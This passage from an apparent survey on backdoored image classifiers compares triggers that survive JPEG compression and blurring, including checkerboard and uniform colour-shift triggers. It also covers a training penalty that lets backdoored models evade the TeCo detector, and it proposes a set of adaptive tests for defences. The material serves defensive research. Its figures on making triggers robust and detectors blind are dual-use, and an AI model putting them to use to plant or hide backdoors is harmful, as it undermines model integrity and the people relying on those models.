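| Finest 4 by 4 DCT coefficients removed | 1.18% | 3.84% | 51.54% | 97.76% |
| Finest 16 by 16 DCT coefficients removed | 0.69% | 0.70% | 25.31% | 88.43% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 44.77% | 89.17% | 52.81% | 98.01% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 0.80% | 0.78% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 0.85% | 0.95% | 3.10% | 52.67% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 pixels | 95.97% | 100.00% | 43.50% | 90.91% |
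| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 pixel | 0.67% | 0.67% | 70.84% | 99.84% |
| Averaging over 3 by 3 pixels | 65.07% | 88.57% | 23.92% | 81.17% |

The coarse pattern at double strength still succeeded at least 88% of the time after high frequencies were removed, so someone who tested only the fine pattern would wrongly conclude that removing them stops the attack. On 224-pixel photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the coarse pattern succeeded 82% to 88% of the time when the test trigger was 1.5 times as strong as in training.

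The coarser squares explain only part of this, because the coarse attack also used more poisoned pictures, with 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 650 instead of 520 on ImageNet. At normal strength, its ASR after high frequencies were removed was only 25% to 52% across the two datasets. With 20 poisoned pictures and no processing, it reached 33.93%, far below the fine pattern's 95.72%. The attacker gains resistance to filtering but needs more poisoned pictures and a more visible trigger.

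The coarse pattern is also the worse choice under mild processing. Away from the picture's edges, averaging over 3 by 3 squares reduces both patterns to exactly a ninth of their amplitude, and the fine pattern succeeded much more often at normal strength despite having a fifth as much poisoned data.

Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether they filtered the training pictures as well as the test pictures. They probably did, because their classifier still recognised 88% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures after averaging over 5 by 5 squares, and a model trained on sharp pictures would normally do much worse. If so, these results also depend on whether a model can learn the trigger from filtered pictures.

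That could explain why the JPEG figures are lower than the flat-grey calculation suggests. A one-pixel checkerboard of 10 grey levels is above the threshold at both quality 75 and quality 50, so a distorted version should reach the model. But ASR was below 1%. Twenty pictures with a distorted pattern may have been too few for the model to learn from.

Yang and colleagues also tested a defense adapted to the trigger, a filter that estimates how much of the one-pixel checkerboard a picture contains and subtracts it. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced ASR to 50.04% and left clean accuracy at 94.72%, but ASR rose to 89.19% when they doubled the trigger's strength. These results are puzzling because, if no pixel reaches pure black or white, the subtraction produces exactly the same picture with or without the trigger, however strong the trigger is. Pixels that do reach those limits could leave some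 of the trigger behind, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether this explains such high ASR.

### A uniform colour shift

*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a trigger that shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, so it adds almost no fine detail. JPEG stores nearly all of this change in the coefficient for each block's overall level, which has a small quantisation step. The attacker only has to contribute poisoned data, which made up 5% of the training set in these tests.

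Jiang and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 test pictures at JPEG quality 75 without retraining the models.

| Trigger | ASR, uncompressed | ASR after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift | 97.55% | 96.89% |
| BadNets | 99.98% | 41.56% |
| Photographic filter | 99.14% | 23.16% |
| Blended picture | 96.03% | 16.72% |
| WaNet | 96.14% | 13.05% |

Four other triggers had an ASR between 9% and 50% after compression. The photographic filter also alters the whole picture, so changing every pixel does not by itself protect a trigger. The comparison somewhat favours the colour shift, because Jiang and colleagues searched for a shift that a stand-in model learned easily, while some of the other attacks used fixed designs.

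WaNet's 13.05% is far below the 77.58% that Li and colleagues measured on the same dataset with a ResNet-18 and a learned codec. Their model was trained on compressed images, while this one was not. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that testing on an ordinary model can greatly underestimate a trigger's effectiveness.

Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences against their own attack. One shifts each incoming picture's colour at random. Its effect was erratic over 50 trials, and it helped only when the shift happened to oppose the trigger. The other varies hue and saturation by up to 30% during training. With this defence, ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 82% and 97%, depending on the colour system that defined the trigger. A more direct countermeasure would be to give every picture the same average colour. This would cancel much of a uniform shift, but it would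 also remove colour information that the classifier may need.

STRIP's overlays destroy the colour shift, so the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean picture and STRIP misses the trigger. A test that applies only JPEG would not reveal this weakness in the detector.

### An attack trained to evade TeCo

TeCo flags an image if some corruptions change its predicted label at a much lower severity than others. To test TeCo against an attacker who knows about it, Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the model's predictions for triggered images change under corruption as they do for the clean originals. They tried three penalty weights on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, SSBA and Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger. The table omits the middle weight.

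| Trigger | Penalty | TeCo's AUROC | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 0.911 | 95.02% | 91.53% |
| BadNets | Lightest | 0.675 | 30.01% | 85.46% |
| BadNets | Heaviest | 0.576 | 73.86% | 51.05% |
| Smooth trigger | None | 0.939 | 98.88% | 92.86% |
| Smooth trigger | Lightest | 0.867 | 94.76% | 89.62% |
| Smooth trigger | Heaviest | 0.859 | 94.43% | 80.22% |
| SSBA | None | 0.868 | 97.19% | 92.70% |
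| SSBA | Lightest | 0.591 | 91.70% | 89.78% |
| SSBA | Heaviest | 0.713 | 91.76% | 71.29% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can partly evade TeCo but must sacrifice attack performance. This fits BadNets. With the lightest penalty, its trigger failed on 70% of pictures, which alone could explain the lower AUROC. If TeCo separated pictures with working triggers from clean ones as well as before, and scored pictures with failed triggers like clean ones, AUROC would be about 0.63, slightly below the measured 0.675.

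The same calculation for SSBA gives about 0.85, far above the measured 0.591. TeCo had become nearly useless against a trigger that still worked on 91.70% of pictures. Making the trigger this hard to detect lowered ASR by 5.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.9 points. SSBA also became harder to detect each time Liu and colleagues made the penalty lighter, so the attacker's best setting may be lighter than any they tried.

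The evasion did not carry over to GTSRB or CIFAR-100. With the lightest penalty, TeCo's AUROC for SSBA fell only from 0.943 to 0.910 on GTSRB and from 0.968 to 0.914 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues do not report ASR for these two runs, but the triggers probably still worked, since TeCo would have had difficulty distinguishing images with inactive triggers from clean ones so well. They used the penalty weight that had been best for SSBA on CIFAR-10, whereas a real attacker could tune it for each dataset. TeCo's resistance to this attack therefore varies with the dataset and cannot be assumed for a new one.

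A detector can also miss a new trigger that wasn't designed to evade it. FREAK, a detector built for high-frequency triggers, flagged only 49.05% of CIFAR-10 images with Yang and colleagues' fine checkerboard, along with 13.86% of clean images. IBD-PSC, which amplifies some of a model's internal signals and checks whether the model's confidence stays stable, flagged 2.7% of triggered images and 5.15% of clean ones.

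### How often researchers run adaptive tests

In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 papers on backdoor defences tested their methods. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This count contradicts the review's introduction, which states that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. However, the count does not measure how strong the tests were, so one poorly tuned attempt counts as much as a thorough search.

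Other practices in these papers also make defences look better than they are. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Most papers do not discuss what happens when the defence is applied to a model without a backdoor. In that situation, TeCo flagged about half of all clean pictures.

Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences under both easy and hard conditions, including adaptive attacks, because a defence that stops a difficult attack may still fail against a simple one. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, BadNets, a simple attack, still had an average ASR of 93.8% under one defence. They also recommend testing attacks that hide in different ways (in the pixels, the frequencies or the model's internal features) rather than many attacks of the same kind. Finally, they recommend repeated runs, because ASR varied widely under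 more than half of the defences when they repeated one BadNets attack ten times.

### A minimum set of tests

For defences against triggers in processed images, these findings suggest six tests.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| A faint, fine trigger in an ordinary model | Whether the defence works in the easy case |
| A large patch or a uniform colour shift | Whether it also stops triggers that do not need fine detail |
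| The faint trigger in a model trained on processed copies | Whether it was relying on the trigger's fragility |
| The same model with a format or setting absent from its training | How far the attacker's preparation carries over |
| For a detector, a model trained to hide the signal it measures | Whether an informed attacker can evade it |
| A model without a backdoor | What the defence costs when there is no attack |

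The training set for the third test should also include processed clean pictures with their correct labels. Otherwise compression itself may become the trigger, as may have happened in Xue and colleagues' experiment. In the fifth test, the tester should tune the attack separately for each dataset and keep trying other settings after finding one that works.

Purifiers need the same tests. If an attacker can run the purifier, the processed copies in the third test should be its outputs.

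Here too, the worst result matters as much as the average, because an attacker can choose the trigger.

In addition to the details that any ASR measurement needs, a report on an adaptive test should state:

- what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether the attacker controlled the training or only some of the data
- which processing the attacker prepared for, and which processing the test applied
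- the number of poisoned pictures and the trigger's strength in training and in testing, for both the ordinary and the adapted attack
- ASR and clean accuracy with and without the defence, for both attacks
- for a detector, its results on active triggers only, and its false positive rate on processed clean pictures
- every adaptation the tester tried, including those that failed, and how the tester chose the settings
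- the spread of results over repeated training runs
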